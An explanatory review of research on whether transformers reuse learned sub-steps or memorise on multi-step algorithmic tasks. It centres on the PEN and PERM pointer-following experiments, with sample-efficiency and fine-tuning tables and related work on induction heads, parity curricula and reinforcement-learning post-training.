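# Do transformers learn reusable sub-steps? Tests of composition and memorisation on multi-step algorithmic tasks

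## What it means to solve a task by reusing sub-steps

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers, and researchers also train small transformers on artificial tasks to study how they learn. Many of these tasks need several steps, such as finding an item in a list, copying the item beside it, and using the copy to find another item. Correct answers often look the same whether the transformer has learned these steps, and could reuse them in other tasks, or has fitted this one task in a way that helps with no other.

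A *primitive* is an elementary operation, such as finding a match. A *composite task* is one whose solution applies several primitives, in sequence or in a graph. A *sub-task* is a smaller training task that uses only one or a few of those primitives.

### Next-token training and attention

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the true next token. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the true token's probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. When the text is a problem followed by its answer, the experimenter can apply the penalty to every token or only to the answer. In *Limits of Transformer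 Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on algorithmic tasks, including two pointer-following tasks named PEN and PERM. They applied the penalty to every token because applying it only to the answer gave worse results.

This objective does not refer to steps, so any weights that lower the penalty satisfy it, including weights that amount to a table of stored answers.

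Attention is the component that makes steps possible, and it works as a form of retrieval. The network uses three learned matrices to compute a *query*, a *key* and a *value* from the vector at each position. It scores the query at the current position against the key at each position it can use, by the formula q·k/√D, where D is the number of entries in each query or key. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If one key matches far better than the rest, the output is close to that key's value. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares this arrangement to a book, where the index helps a reader find the page and the page contains the content.

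One such unit is an attention head. A layer has several heads, which work in parallel and add their results to the vectors that later layers use. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head as moving information from one position to another, with the choice of source position separate from the choice of what to move. In principle, then, a head can use the same method of choosing a position to move many different kinds of information.

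### Retrieval, copying and pointers

Procedures that recur in this research include retrieving an item by its key and copying a sequence. In retrieval, a network given the pairs K 4, M 7, R 2 and then the key M should answer 7. To copy a sequence, the network must repeatedly find the place it has reached and take the next item to the right.

The third is following a pointer to the next pointer. Given the pairs A C, B D, C B and the starting point A, looking up A gives C, looking up C gives B, and looking up B gives D. Each retrieval is a *hop*, and an intermediate result that links one hop to the next is a *bridge entity*. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) treats this chained task, "k-hop induction", as a generalisation of the single retrieval. A network with a general retrieval step could therefore solve the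 chained task by repeating that step, though it might instead learn the two tasks separately.

The simplest learned case of match-then-copy is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues found in small transformers that had only attention layers. If the context contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the induction head raises the probability of B. It takes two layers:

1. At the position of B, a head in the first layer attends to the previous position and adds a copy of A's information to B's vector.
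2. At the second A, a head in a later layer forms a query for A. The query matches the key at B's position, because that vector now carries A's information. The head copies B into the prediction.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that one layer is not enough because B and the second A share no information at the start. They proved that training can move the weights of their simplified two-layer model in only 19 directions, and found in experiments that three of these suffice for the induction head. One makes the first layer attend to the preceding item, one makes the second layer match on what the first retrieved, and one outputs the result.

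The rule works whatever A and B are, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made this part of the definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They count a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one earlier and raises that token's probability. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on familiar word pairs.

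In ordinary text, a correct prediction doesn't show whether a model copied a word from the context or recalled a stored association. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give the example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", where the next word, "Susie", could come from either source. They built a task with no associations to store, in which the context is a list of random vectors, the query correlates with one of them, and the answer depends on the vector after it. Transformers that solved the task used a previous-token head and an induction head. The researchers then froze the inside of a trained network and retrained only its input and output layers on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters. The network adapted quickly, which is good evidence that the match-and-copy step did not depend on the original data.

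Stored associations can also hinder a network from learning retrieval, because it gets little training signal for a general step while stored answers already cover most of its data. In their 2026 paper, Musat and colleagues studied a two-layer attention-only model that could learn both solutions, and the stored associations formed first. They proved that the induction head then receives only about r + (1 − r)v of the training signal it would otherwise get, where r is the share of queries about rare tokens, which have no usual partner, and v is the share of the remaining queries whose answer differs from the usual partner. With r at 5% and v at 10%, that is 14.5%.

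Models can also copy without relying on induction heads. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a dedicated copying component, which copied random sequences better than ordinary models despite having far fewer induction heads (4 versus 13 to 15 in one comparison). The absence of an induction head is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a copying procedure.

### Counting what a model must store

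In a hypothetical example, there are 20 functions, each of which turns any of 100 symbols into another symbol. Each task is to find the result of applying a chain of these functions to a starting symbol.

With 20 functions and 100 symbols, a model that memorises two-step chains needs an answer for every combination of first function, second function and starting symbol, which is 20 × 20 × 100 = 40,000 answers. For three-step chains it needs 800,000. A model that reuses steps needs 20 × 100 = 2,000 entries, one for each pair of function and symbol, plus a rule for chaining them, however long the chain is. In general, for N functions, S symbols and chains of length L, a model needs N^L × S answers to memorise the chains but N × S entries to reuse steps.

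The experiments also build many combinations from a few functions. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used chains of five steps, where each step either applied one of its own four functions or did nothing. That gives 5^5 = 3,125 combinations. If any step can use any of the 20 functions or do nothing, there are about four million.

The two models also behave differently. Suppose training covers 300 of the 400 possible two-step pairs. The model that reuses steps has everything it needs to answer the other 100, while the memoriser can answer only those that happen to compute the same function as a pair it has seen. If the model that reuses steps knew the 2,000 entries beforehand, it only had to learn the chaining rule, which should take few examples.

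*Memorisation* means storing answers for seen inputs or seen combinations, with no procedure that carries over to new ones. A network that memorises combinations can still handle some new inputs. If each function is regular, such as a shift along the list of symbols, the network could fit a separate rule to each of the 300 pairs. It would answer correctly for symbols it had never seen with those pairs, but would have no rule for the remaining 100. A network can also reuse some steps and memorise the rest.

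### Three claims behind the word "compositional"

Researchers often call a model that reuses steps compositional, but they do not all mean the same thing. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) gives this as one reason why the dispute over neural networks has stayed open. The word can refer to at least three claims, each of which can be true without the other two: that the learned solution has parts, that the learning process builds on parts already known, and that the behaviour extends to new combinations.

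*Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) defines a network as having "structural compositionality" if it contains a subnetwork that performs one of two subroutines but not the other, and if removing that subnetwork harms the first subroutine while leaving the second largely intact. A network can meet this definition and still fail on new combinations. For example, a network might start from random weights and train only on two-step chains in which functions 1 to 10 always come first and functions 11 to 20 always come second. It might build one table for each position. This solution has parts, even though the network had none before training, but it fails when function 15 comes first because the first table has no entry for it. Lepori and colleagues give another example, a system that represents shape and colour separately but still labels a blue circle red because it assigns blue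 a low prior probability.

A learner can use known sub-steps to learn a task and then stop using them. A child who can add works out 7 × 8 by repeated addition, and after enough practice answers 56 from memory. Recalling 56 involves no addition, and recall alone can't produce a product the child hasn't memorised, such as 13 × 17. Similarly, a network that already knew the 20 functions might learn its training chains quickly but end up storing one answer per chain.

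A network can handle new combinations of functions without computing the expected sub-steps. Suppose each function shifts a symbol a fixed number of places around a circle of 100. A network trained only on chains of these functions could add up the shifts and move the starting symbol once. It would be right about pairs of functions it had never seen, yet it would never compute the symbol that the first function produces. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe a similar case from animal research. In a test meant to require reasoning about "same" and "different", some animals succeeded by responding to how varied the items were.

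Combinations can be new to different degrees. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Hadley proposed for language in 1994. At the weak end, a learner handles new sentences only if each word appears in a grammatical position where it has appeared before. At the strong end, it also handles words in new positions. The network with two tables might pass the weak test but fails the strong one.

Researchers have long inferred from a system's behaviour that it has reusable parts, because such parts would explain the behaviour. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) attributes this reasoning to the classical theorists of compositionality. The circle of shifts shows how this inference can be wrong when a system succeeds. It can also be wrong to conclude from a failure that the parts are missing since, as Vegner and colleagues note, one part of a system may represent the task properly while a later part spoils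 the output.

### Why a high test score leaves the question open

Researchers usually test a trained network on new inputs from the same distribution as its training data. A network can pass this test by using a *shortcut*, a rule that gives right answers on that distribution without carrying out the intended steps. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. The pictures can be sorted by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location, which was correlated with object type in this dataset. All three rules score well on new pictures from the same distribution. The network trained in the paper used location.

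In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in a multi-step task. The task is to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules, which can take a chain of up to six deductions. They generated examples either by picking the facts and rules first and working out the answers, or by picking the answers first and choosing facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any example in the set, and the correct procedure for solving them is the same.

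BERT, a transformer from 2018, trained on problems from the rules-first method and scored 95.5% on fresh six-step problems of that kind. On six-step problems from the answers-first method it scored 57.3%, where guessing true or false would score about 50%. BERT has the capacity to solve these problems, since the team had set its weights by hand so that it solved every one. They concluded that in training it had instead learned to rely on statistical features, such as the number of rules. The more rules a problem has, the more likely it is that the statement follows. Training on both kinds of problem together did not fix this, as accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2% when the team slightly changed the answers-first method. BERT is small and old, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but a test on fresh problems from the training method can miss this reliance in any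 model.

### Written steps, probes and patches

The output a network is trained to produce also affects what we can conclude from its success. Suppose the first function turns symbol 17 into 42 and the second turns 42 into 8. A *direct model* is trained to output only the final answer, 8. A *step-by-step model* is trained to output the intermediate results before the answer, so it outputs 42 and then 8. The direct model must compute the whole chain in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The step-by-step model can use the 42 it has just written as input for the next step, so it needs to apply only one function at a time. But its training data also showed where each step ends, so its success does not show that it would have found the steps without that help.

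If a direct model produces the intermediate 42, it does so only in its *activations*, the numbers the network computes while processing an input. *Probing* means training a small separate classifier to read a value such as the 42 from those activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

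*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and observes whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer then shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried the information that determines which of the two cities the model outputs.

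Researchers combine these tools into several kinds of test. A *data-efficiency comparison* measures whether a network needs fewer examples to learn the composite task once it has learned the sub-tasks. In a *decompositionality test*, researchers train the network only on the composite task, then measure how well it does the sub-tasks or how quickly it learns them. To test a *held-out composition*, they keep some combination of known primitives out of training and check the network's answers on it. They use mathematical proofs to study which compositions a given kind of network can represent, and which it can learn from a given amount of data. They also inspect activations and weights to see whether a network computes the intermediate results, and whether the same components do so in more than one task.

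## Does knowing the sub-tasks reduce the examples needed for the whole task?

If networks reuse sub-steps, those that know the sub-tasks should need fewer examples of the composite task. Thomm and colleagues tested this by training transformers on four composite tasks, with and without the sub-tasks. Learning a composite task took far more examples than learning all its sub-tasks together, and adding the sub-tasks to the training brought no significant benefit. The team took this as evidence that the networks had learned each composite task from scratch instead of reusing the sub-tasks. The need for many examples is well supported for these tasks, but the evidence against reuse is weaker.

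### Independent observability and the four hypotheses

The comparison is only fair if the network has a chance to learn every primitive from the sub-tasks. Each primitive could have its own sub-task, but in real data operations usually occur together. Thomm and colleagues instead required each primitive to be *independently observable*, which means that some sub-task uses it alone or combines it only with primitives that are independently observable in other sub-tasks. For example, suppose one sub-task is to follow a chain of matching words, and another is to follow the chain and then reverse it. Reversal never occurs alone, but a learner that has learned matching from the first sub-task can work out that the rest of the second is reversal.

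They then set out four hypotheses about how many examples a transformer needs to learn a composite task, given enough examples to learn every sub-task in the same training run:

- **H1:** a constant number of examples.
- **H2:** fewer than its hardest sub-task needs.
- **H3:** fewer than all its sub-tasks need together.
- **H4:** more than all its sub-tasks need together.

They used H1 only when prompting large pre-trained models, so the training experiments distinguish among the other three. H3 is lenient because a network could meet it even if it relearned every primitive within the composite task, as long as learning to combine them took almost no extra examples.

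### The four composite tasks

In Pointer Execution's Neighbour (PEN), the input is a list of short words, most of them made of two letters, a digit and two more letters. Each word points to the word that begins with its last two letters. The network must start at the first word, follow the pointers, and output the word to the right of each word it reaches.

In the input "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql", the starting word is ab, and its right neighbour, xy, is the first output. Next, ab points to ab4fq, whose right neighbour, wv7ql, is the second output. No word begins with fq, so the answer is "xy wv7ql".

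The answer contains only the neighbours, so the network has to find its place in the chain again before it writes each new word. After writing xy, it can do this in three steps:

1. *Left*: find xy in the input and take the word to its left, which is ab.
2. *Match*: find the word that begins with ab, which is ab4fq.
3. *Right*: take the word to the right of ab4fq, which is wv7ql.

Copying a list exercises *right*, and copying it in reverse exercises *left*. The Pointer Execution sub-task, which outputs the matched words, exercises *match*. A fourth sub-task, Pointer Execution Verbose, outputs both the matched words and their neighbours. It adds no new primitive, and the team included it to make PEN easier to learn.

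PEN also contains "attention traps", which are false matches among the neighbours. One of the longer examples is "ab xy nb3ac xy2wv fq0zz xy5wv ab4fq wv7ql rt8gt ry4up ac3rt wv5ql", with the answer "xy wv7ql xy5wv". If a network skips the *left* step after writing xy and looks for a word that begins with xy, it finds xy2wv and xy5wv, neither of which is the correct next word. The input also contains a decoy chain, from nb3ac to ac3rt to rt8gt, so a network can't identify the right words just by checking whether they belong to a chain.

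In Pointer Execution Reverse Multicount (PERM), which has no neighbours or traps, the network follows the pointers and outputs the words it visited in reverse order, each with a number. The number is the count of matches up to that word multiplied by how many of those led left in the input. If the network has made four matches and three of them led left, the number is 12. The primitives are matching, reversing and this double count. One sub-task uses matching alone, another adds reversing, and the third adds counting to matching.

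The other two tasks come from earlier research. In Highest Subsequence Sum, the network must find the largest total it can make from a list of numbers without using two adjacent ones. It can do this by moving along the list and updating the best total so far:

best(i + 1) = max(best(i − 1) + number(i + 1), best(i))

For the list 3, 5, 4, the best totals are 3, 5 and 7. The single sub-task is to write out these running totals and state whether each new number was used.

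In the multiplication task, the network multiplies two multi-digit numbers. The sub-tasks are multiplying a number by one digit and adding numbers. To work out 47 × 36 this way, the network computes 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 3 = 141, shifts 141 one place left to make 1,410, and adds 282 and 1,410 to get 1,692. Neither sub-task includes the shift.

### How many examples the composite tasks needed

Thomm and colleagues trained 12-layer networks with 150 million weights, based on the design of Meta's LLaMA models. The networks read the tasks character by character, and a label at the start of each example identified the task. When the researchers included sub-tasks, they trained the network on all the tasks at once. They tested it on new examples from the same distribution and counted a task as learned only if accuracy was almost perfect.

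For PEN, the networks trained on 20,000 examples each of copying and reverse copying, 60,000 of Pointer Execution and 100,000 of the verbose version. For PERM, they trained on 40,000 examples each of matching and matching with counting, and 150,000 of matching with reversal. They also trained on 25,000 examples of the running-totals sub-task, 10,000 of single-digit multiplication and 190,000 of addition. They learned nearly all of these sub-tasks to an accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00.

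The accuracies on the composite tasks were as follows. A dash means that the team reported no run.

| Composite task | Examples of the composite task | Accuracy with sub-tasks | Accuracy without sub-tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PEN | 100,000 | 0.00 | – |
| | 300,000 | – | 0.00 |
| | 500,000 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| | 750,000 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| PERM | 150,000 | 0.25 | – |
| | 230,000 | 0.30 | – |
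| | 500,000 | – | 0.21 |
| | 1,000,000 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| | 1,500,000 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| | 2,000,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Highest Subsequence Sum | 25,000 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | 50,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| | 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | 200,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Multiplication | 200,000 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| | 400,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| | 800,000 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| | 1,600,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

With 100,000 examples of PEN, the network scored 0.00, despite solving copying, reverse copying and Pointer Execution almost perfectly. With a million, it scored 0.97. The team describes this as roughly ten times the sum of the sub-tasks, but that sum leaves out the examples of the verbose version. Including them raises the sum to 200,000, so a million is only five times as many. The results are consistent with H4 on either count. No run used exactly 200,000 PEN examples, but even 500,000 gave only 0.93, short of the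 team's standard.

The million examples contain about as many words as a typical 13-year-old has heard. The team notes that the number of tokens is about six times that number of words, but each token is a single character, and most words in the task have five characters and a space.

PERM's sub-tasks had 230,000 examples in total. With the same number of PERM examples, the network scored 0.30, and with two million it scored 0.91. The paper says that perfect accuracy takes almost ten times the sub-task total, but no PERM run with the sub-tasks scored above 0.91. Highest Subsequence Sum reached 0.99 with eight times as many examples as its sub-task. Multiplication had reached only 0.77 with eight times its sub-task total, so the experiment does not show how many examples it would need. This failure is also hard to interpret because the sub-tasks omit the shift.

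These ratios are also approximate because the sums count the examples that the team supplied, which may be more than the sub-tasks needed. If 5,000 examples are enough to learn copying, for instance, the ratio given for PEN is too low. The ratios also depend on how the team divided each task. Thomm and colleagues acknowledge that other sets of sub-tasks are possible and that the inefficiency they measured is relative to their own set, though they expect other divisions to give similar results. Larger sub-tasks, such as one that exercises *left* and *match* together, would probably raise the sum and leave less for the model to combine.

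In slides for a talk on the paper, Thomm and colleagues go further and state that transformers need an exponential number of examples to learn a composition. That is a claim about how the number of examples grows as compositions get larger. The experiments can't show this because they give the number for just four tasks, each with a fixed set of primitives. The paper does prove a theorem about growth, but for specially constructed problems.

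### Did the networks reuse the sub-tasks?

A result under H4 does not show whether a network reuses the primitives it has learned. Suppose a network reuses all three PEN primitives but needs 300,000 examples to learn to apply *left*, then *match*, then *right*. It falls under H4 even though it never learned a primitive twice. A composite task requires examples for learning how to combine the primitives as well as for relearning any the network does not reuse, and adding up the examples needed for each sub-task does not estimate how many are needed for combining them.

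Comparing accuracy with and without the sub-tasks is more informative, because a network that reuses them should do better when it has them. With the most data, the sub-tasks did not improve accuracy on PEN (0.97 with them, 0.98 without) or PERM (0.91 with them, 0.98 without). The most consistent evidence against a benefit comes from Highest Subsequence Sum, where the two scores differed by at most 0.01 at every size. However, the sub-task there has the network write out each running total, while the composite task requires the final one, so a network could learn to write the totals one by one and still be unable to compute them internally.

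Training on the sub-tasks often seemed to help when the networks had less data. With 500,000 PEN examples, networks scored 0.93 with the sub-tasks and 0.74 without. With 1.5 million PERM examples, they scored 0.91 with the sub-tasks and 0.65 without. A network trained on the sub-tasks and 150,000 PERM examples scored 0.25, slightly more than the 0.21 of a network trained on 500,000 PERM examples alone. On multiplication, the sub-tasks raised the score by 0.09 at 200,000 examples and 0.05 at 400,000. We would expect this pattern if the sub-tasks helped when composite examples were scarce but stopped mattering once the network had plenty.

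These gains could also be due to chance, because each score comes from a single training run. Without the sub-tasks, PERM accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when the data grew from 1 million to 1.5 million examples. More data is unlikely to have made the network worse, so runs probably differ by enough to hide the effect of half a million examples. Several runs at each size, from different random starting weights, would show which gains are real. For now, the table is much stronger evidence that the sub-tasks don't help when composite data is plentiful than that the network doesn't reuse them.

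The training method may also have hidden some reuse. The networks trained on the sub-tasks and the composite task at the same time, so they were working on PEN problems before they had learned the primitives. A network that learned the sub-tasks first might have done better. Learning may also have carried over from PEN to a sub-task. Accuracy on the verbose version rose from 0.91 with 100,000 PEN examples to 0.99 with 500,000, with the same number of verbose examples. The team found a similar effect when they fine-tuned PEN-trained networks on the verbose version, and they suggest that the learned solution may be partly compositional even though the learning process is not.

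### Why stepping left was hard

Thomm and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with 28 million weights, and gave it extra training on the intermediate steps of PEN. They added one output halfway through its layers to predict the answer word the network had just produced, and another three-quarters of the way through to predict the word to the left of that word in the input. With 300,000 PEN examples and no sub-tasks, this network scored 0.98, while the larger network without the extra outputs scored 0.00.

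The likely explanation is that the larger network could represent the solution but rarely found it from final answers alone. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra outputs, because the networks also differed in size and the team reports no results for a small network without those outputs. The result still falls under H4, because 300,000 examples is more than the sub-tasks need in total on either count.

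*Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning Algorithmic Compositions* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the smaller network learned almost immediately to find the current word, and to find the *right* word once it had the *left* one, but had difficulty learning the *left* step. The paper connects this difficulty to induction heads, which can carry out the *right* step, whereas the *left* step requires the inverse. Yet when reverse copying was a separate task, the networks learned it as fast as ordinary copying.

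One possible reason is that the networks learned to copy in reverse without learning a *left* step that PEN could use. To reverse a list, a network can count positions back from the end without having to find a particular word and look to its left. Counting doesn't help in PEN because the pointers jump around the list. Testing this conjecture would require looking inside the networks. Independent observability ensures that a learner could infer each primitive from the sub-tasks, but if the conjecture is right, a network may solve a sub-task another way and never learn the primitive in a form it can apply elsewhere.

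The results for the verbose version fit this explanation. Once a network has written both the matched words and their neighbours, its place in the chain can be found from its own output, without stepping left. Two of the runs on this version reached 0.99 with 100,000 examples, while none of the PEN runs with 500,000 examples got above 0.93.

The design of an ordinary transformer could also make reuse difficult. Each layer has its own weights, so a matching step learned in one layer must be learned again before another layer can use it. Thomm and colleagues therefore trained a version in which all layers share the same weights. With the PERM sub-tasks, it scored 0.26 with 150,000 PERM examples and 0.29 with 230,000, about the same as the ordinary network. It scored 0.98 with 1.5 million and 0.99 with two million, compared with 0.91 for the ordinary network at both sizes. Sharing weights may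 have helped when data was plentiful, but it did not bring the task within H3. The team reports no runs of this version on PERM alone, so the higher scores could reflect easier learning in general rather than better use of the sub-tasks. Another version, in which the layers drew their weights from a common pool, did consistently worse on a range of small algorithmic tasks, and the team did not pursue it.

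### A search that learned PEN from one example

To show that PEN is not hard to infer from a few examples, Thomm and colleagues wrote a search program that learns the task from a single example when it has the primitives from the start. This makes the need for so many examples more surprising.

The program searches for a table of instructions that gives the next action based on the results of the last two. There are eight actions, including *left*, *match*, *right*, fetching the last word of the answer and outputting the current word. There are 11 possible results, so the table needs an instruction for each of 11 × 11 = 121 pairs, and there are 8^121, or about 1.9 × 10^109, possible tables. The program changes entries step by step to get more words of the answer right, and starts again if it gets stuck. It needs to try only a tiny fraction of the tables, because a partly correct table already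 produces some correct words.

The team compares this single example with the million that the transformer needed. The comparison shows that one example contains enough information to work out how the primitives fit together, but it greatly overstates how inefficient the transformer is. The search receives each primitive as an exact function that accepts the output of any other. It also receives ready-made checks for whether the answer has just begun and whether a match has failed. A transformer has to learn the primitives from data, represent each result in a form the next primitive can use, and find the right order. The search only has to find the order, so its success doesn't show which of these the transformer has trouble with.

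### Sparse parity, where the sub-tasks were essential

Sub-tasks made a very large difference in the experiments in *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025). The networks were multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. They have no attention and pass a fixed-size input through a few layers of units. The task was to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd or even.

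Each input had 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stood for a fixed, non-overlapping group of four task bits, and the network had to learn which bits were in which group. If one control bit was on, the correct answer was the parity of its group, which the researchers call an "atomic" example. If all four were on, the task was composite, and the answer was the parity of all 16 bits in the four groups.

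The researchers trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four atomic tasks and the composite task. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of them learned the composite task, typically after no more than 200 million. Only a fifth of the examples were composite, so a typical successful network had seen at most 40 million composite examples. The researchers also trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples, which is at least 50 times as many.

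Parity is unusually hard to learn from the composite task alone because training gives a network almost no indication that it is getting closer. Changing any one of the 16 bits changes the answer, so a network that uses only 15 of them can do no better than guess. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the four small parities in their first layer and combined them in the second, which reduces the composite task to a parity of four values.

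Their comparison of different depths supports this explanation. When they trained networks with only one hidden layer on the same mixture, 19 of 40 learned the composite task, and more slowly than the two-layer networks. A wider single-layer network with about as many weights as the two-layer one succeeded in only 16 of 40 runs, so size probably doesn't fully explain the two-layer networks' advantage. But the single-layer networks still learned faster from the mixture than networks trained on composite examples alone. They had no later layer in which to combine the small parities, so some of the benefit must have come from something else. For example, the atomic tasks may have helped the networks find which 16 of the 64 bits mattered.

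Needing fewer examples therefore does not prove that a network reuses sub-steps, and needing just as many does not rule out reuse. A useful control would replace the sub-task examples with the same number of examples that share their format but do not contain the primitives. If the reduction remained, it would have to come from something other than reuse.

The sub-tasks have less to contribute in pointer following (PEN) than in parity. A PEN answer has several words, and a network can reduce its penalty by getting some of them right or by learning which words are plausible. Training can therefore make progress without the sub-tasks, and the transformers reached 0.98 on PEN alone. The sub-tasks also match the composite task less closely in PEN. In the parity experiment, the answer to each atomic task is an intermediate value that the composite task needs, computed from the same bits in the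 same positions. In PEN, copying a list does not produce an intermediate result that the network can use in its solution.

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. They and Thomm and colleagues also used different kinds of network, so we can't tell from this comparison alone how much of the difference in results comes from the task.

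### Later work on transformers

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* that easier examples can also be essential for transformers on a task that resembles pointer following. The learner starts with one item from a list and passes it through k steps. Each step applies a hidden rearrangement of the list, which the learner must discover in training, and then a rearrangement given in the input. If the training data contains only full-length chains, a broad class of learning methods that models gradient descent needs either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with k. If the data also contains shorter chains, a simplified transformer can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially, whether the shorter chains come first or all lengths are mixed together.

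Wang and colleagues point out that a shallow network can represent parity, whereas their task requires a deeper transformer, so the benefit of easier data is not limited to parity or to multilayer perceptrons. In their task, a chain of two steps uses the same hidden rearrangements, in the same format, as a chain of four, so whatever the network learns from the short chain is part of the long one. The sub-tasks for PEN, copying and reverse copying, have no such direct relation to the full task.

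In experiments, transformers have benefited from seeing sub-tasks in their input. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to infer a function from examples in the input. The function was a double exponential, made of two single exponentials, in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value. Some models saw examples of the single exponentials first, while others saw only examples of the full function. The models trained with the sub-tasks could solve new compositions without any examples of the full function, and they were more robust than the other models when given inputs of the same length. But the models used different strategies depending on how the researchers arranged the sub-tasks, so better performance did not always come from the same computation.

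*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports the closest counterpart for language models to the comparison by Thomm and colleagues. The researchers first trained models on worked examples of either two atomic skills or the composite task, with the same number of examples and the same mix of reasoning lengths. They then trained both on the composite task with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The models that began with atomic skills needed fewer initial examples to generalise after reinforcement learning. In a separate test, training on just 50 composite examples significantly improved a model that already had the atomic skills. These results are much closer than the PEN results to what we would expect if models reuse sub-steps. One difference is that these models learned the skills before they trained on the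 composite task, whereas the networks in the PEN experiment learned everything at once.

Other work with language models indicates that some composite examples are still necessary. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on two kinds of problem in finite-field arithmetic, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Models that had learned each kind of problem only separately did not improve on the chains, but models whose earlier training included chains of two did. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for operations on data structures. Reinforcement learning on single operations often made models better at those operations but did not reliably help with sequences of them. Training on sequences substantially improved performance on them and largely preserved or improved performance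 on single operations.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) separates the effect of lacking a primitive from that of lacking practice at combining primitives, which the number of composite examples alone can't distinguish. The researchers trained one model on one of two required primitives and another on both. They gave each model the same 100 or 300 composite examples, then applied reinforcement learning and tested it on 150 new compositions, with 64 attempts at each. With 100 composite examples, the model that lacked a primitive still did not improve under reinforcement learning. The model with both primitives could not combine them reliably at first, but composite examples made it more likely to produce complete solutions, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

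## Training on the whole task and testing on its parts

A decompositionality test reverses the order used in the data-efficiency comparison. The network learns the whole task first and is given the sub-tasks only afterwards. The test can therefore detect parts that the network learned without separate training on them, even if it needed a million examples to learn them.

### What each kind of learner should do

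Suppose a network was trained only on three-step chains of the 20 functions in the earlier example. If it stored an answer for every chain and starting symbol, it has no entry for function 7 alone and must learn that function from scratch. If it instead stored one table per function, it can already apply function 7 and only has to learn to recognise a request for a single function.

Whether a model that has learned a shortcut passes the test depends on whether the shortcut also works on single steps. The BERT model that relied on the number of rules would do badly on single deductions if that number did not help predict the answer. But a network that adds up shifts around a circle would pass, since one shift is a sum with one term. A pass therefore shows that the network can do the sub-task, but not that it does so when computing the composite answer.

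A failure can mislead too. To write a neighbour in PEN, the pointer-following task, a network probably has to find the matched word beside it, but training on PEN never rewards it for writing that matched word. The label that identifies the sub-task is new to it as well. Researchers can get round this by *fine-tuning* the network, which means training it further on a small set of sub-task examples, and seeing how quickly it learns. The full design has four steps:

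1. Train a network on the composite task alone until it solves new examples almost perfectly.
2. Make several copies and fine-tune each on a different number of sub-task examples.
3. Test each copy on new sub-task examples.
4. Train fresh networks, from random weights, on the same numbers of sub-task examples and compare their accuracy with that of the copies.

The copies should learn no faster than the fresh networks if the first network only memorised. If it has reusable parts, the copies should need far fewer examples, because they only have to learn which result to write.

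### Fine-tuning the pointer-following networks

Thomm and colleagues carried out the first three steps. They took a network that had scored 0.98 on PEN after a million examples and fine-tuned it on the verbose version, where the answer contains both the matched words and their neighbours. They also took a network that had scored 0.98 on PERM after two million examples and fine-tuned it on plain Pointer Execution, where the answer is the matched words in order.

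| Composite task learned first | Sub-task | Fine-tuning examples | Accuracy on the sub-task |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PEN | Pointer Execution Verbose | 2,000 | 0.48 |
| | | 8,000 | 0.92 |
| | | 12,000 | 0.93 |
| | | 25,000 | 0.97 |
| | | 50,000 | 0.99 |
| PERM | Pointer Execution | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| | | 3,000 | 0.96 |
| | | 5,000 | 0.97 |
| | | 10,000 | 0.98 |
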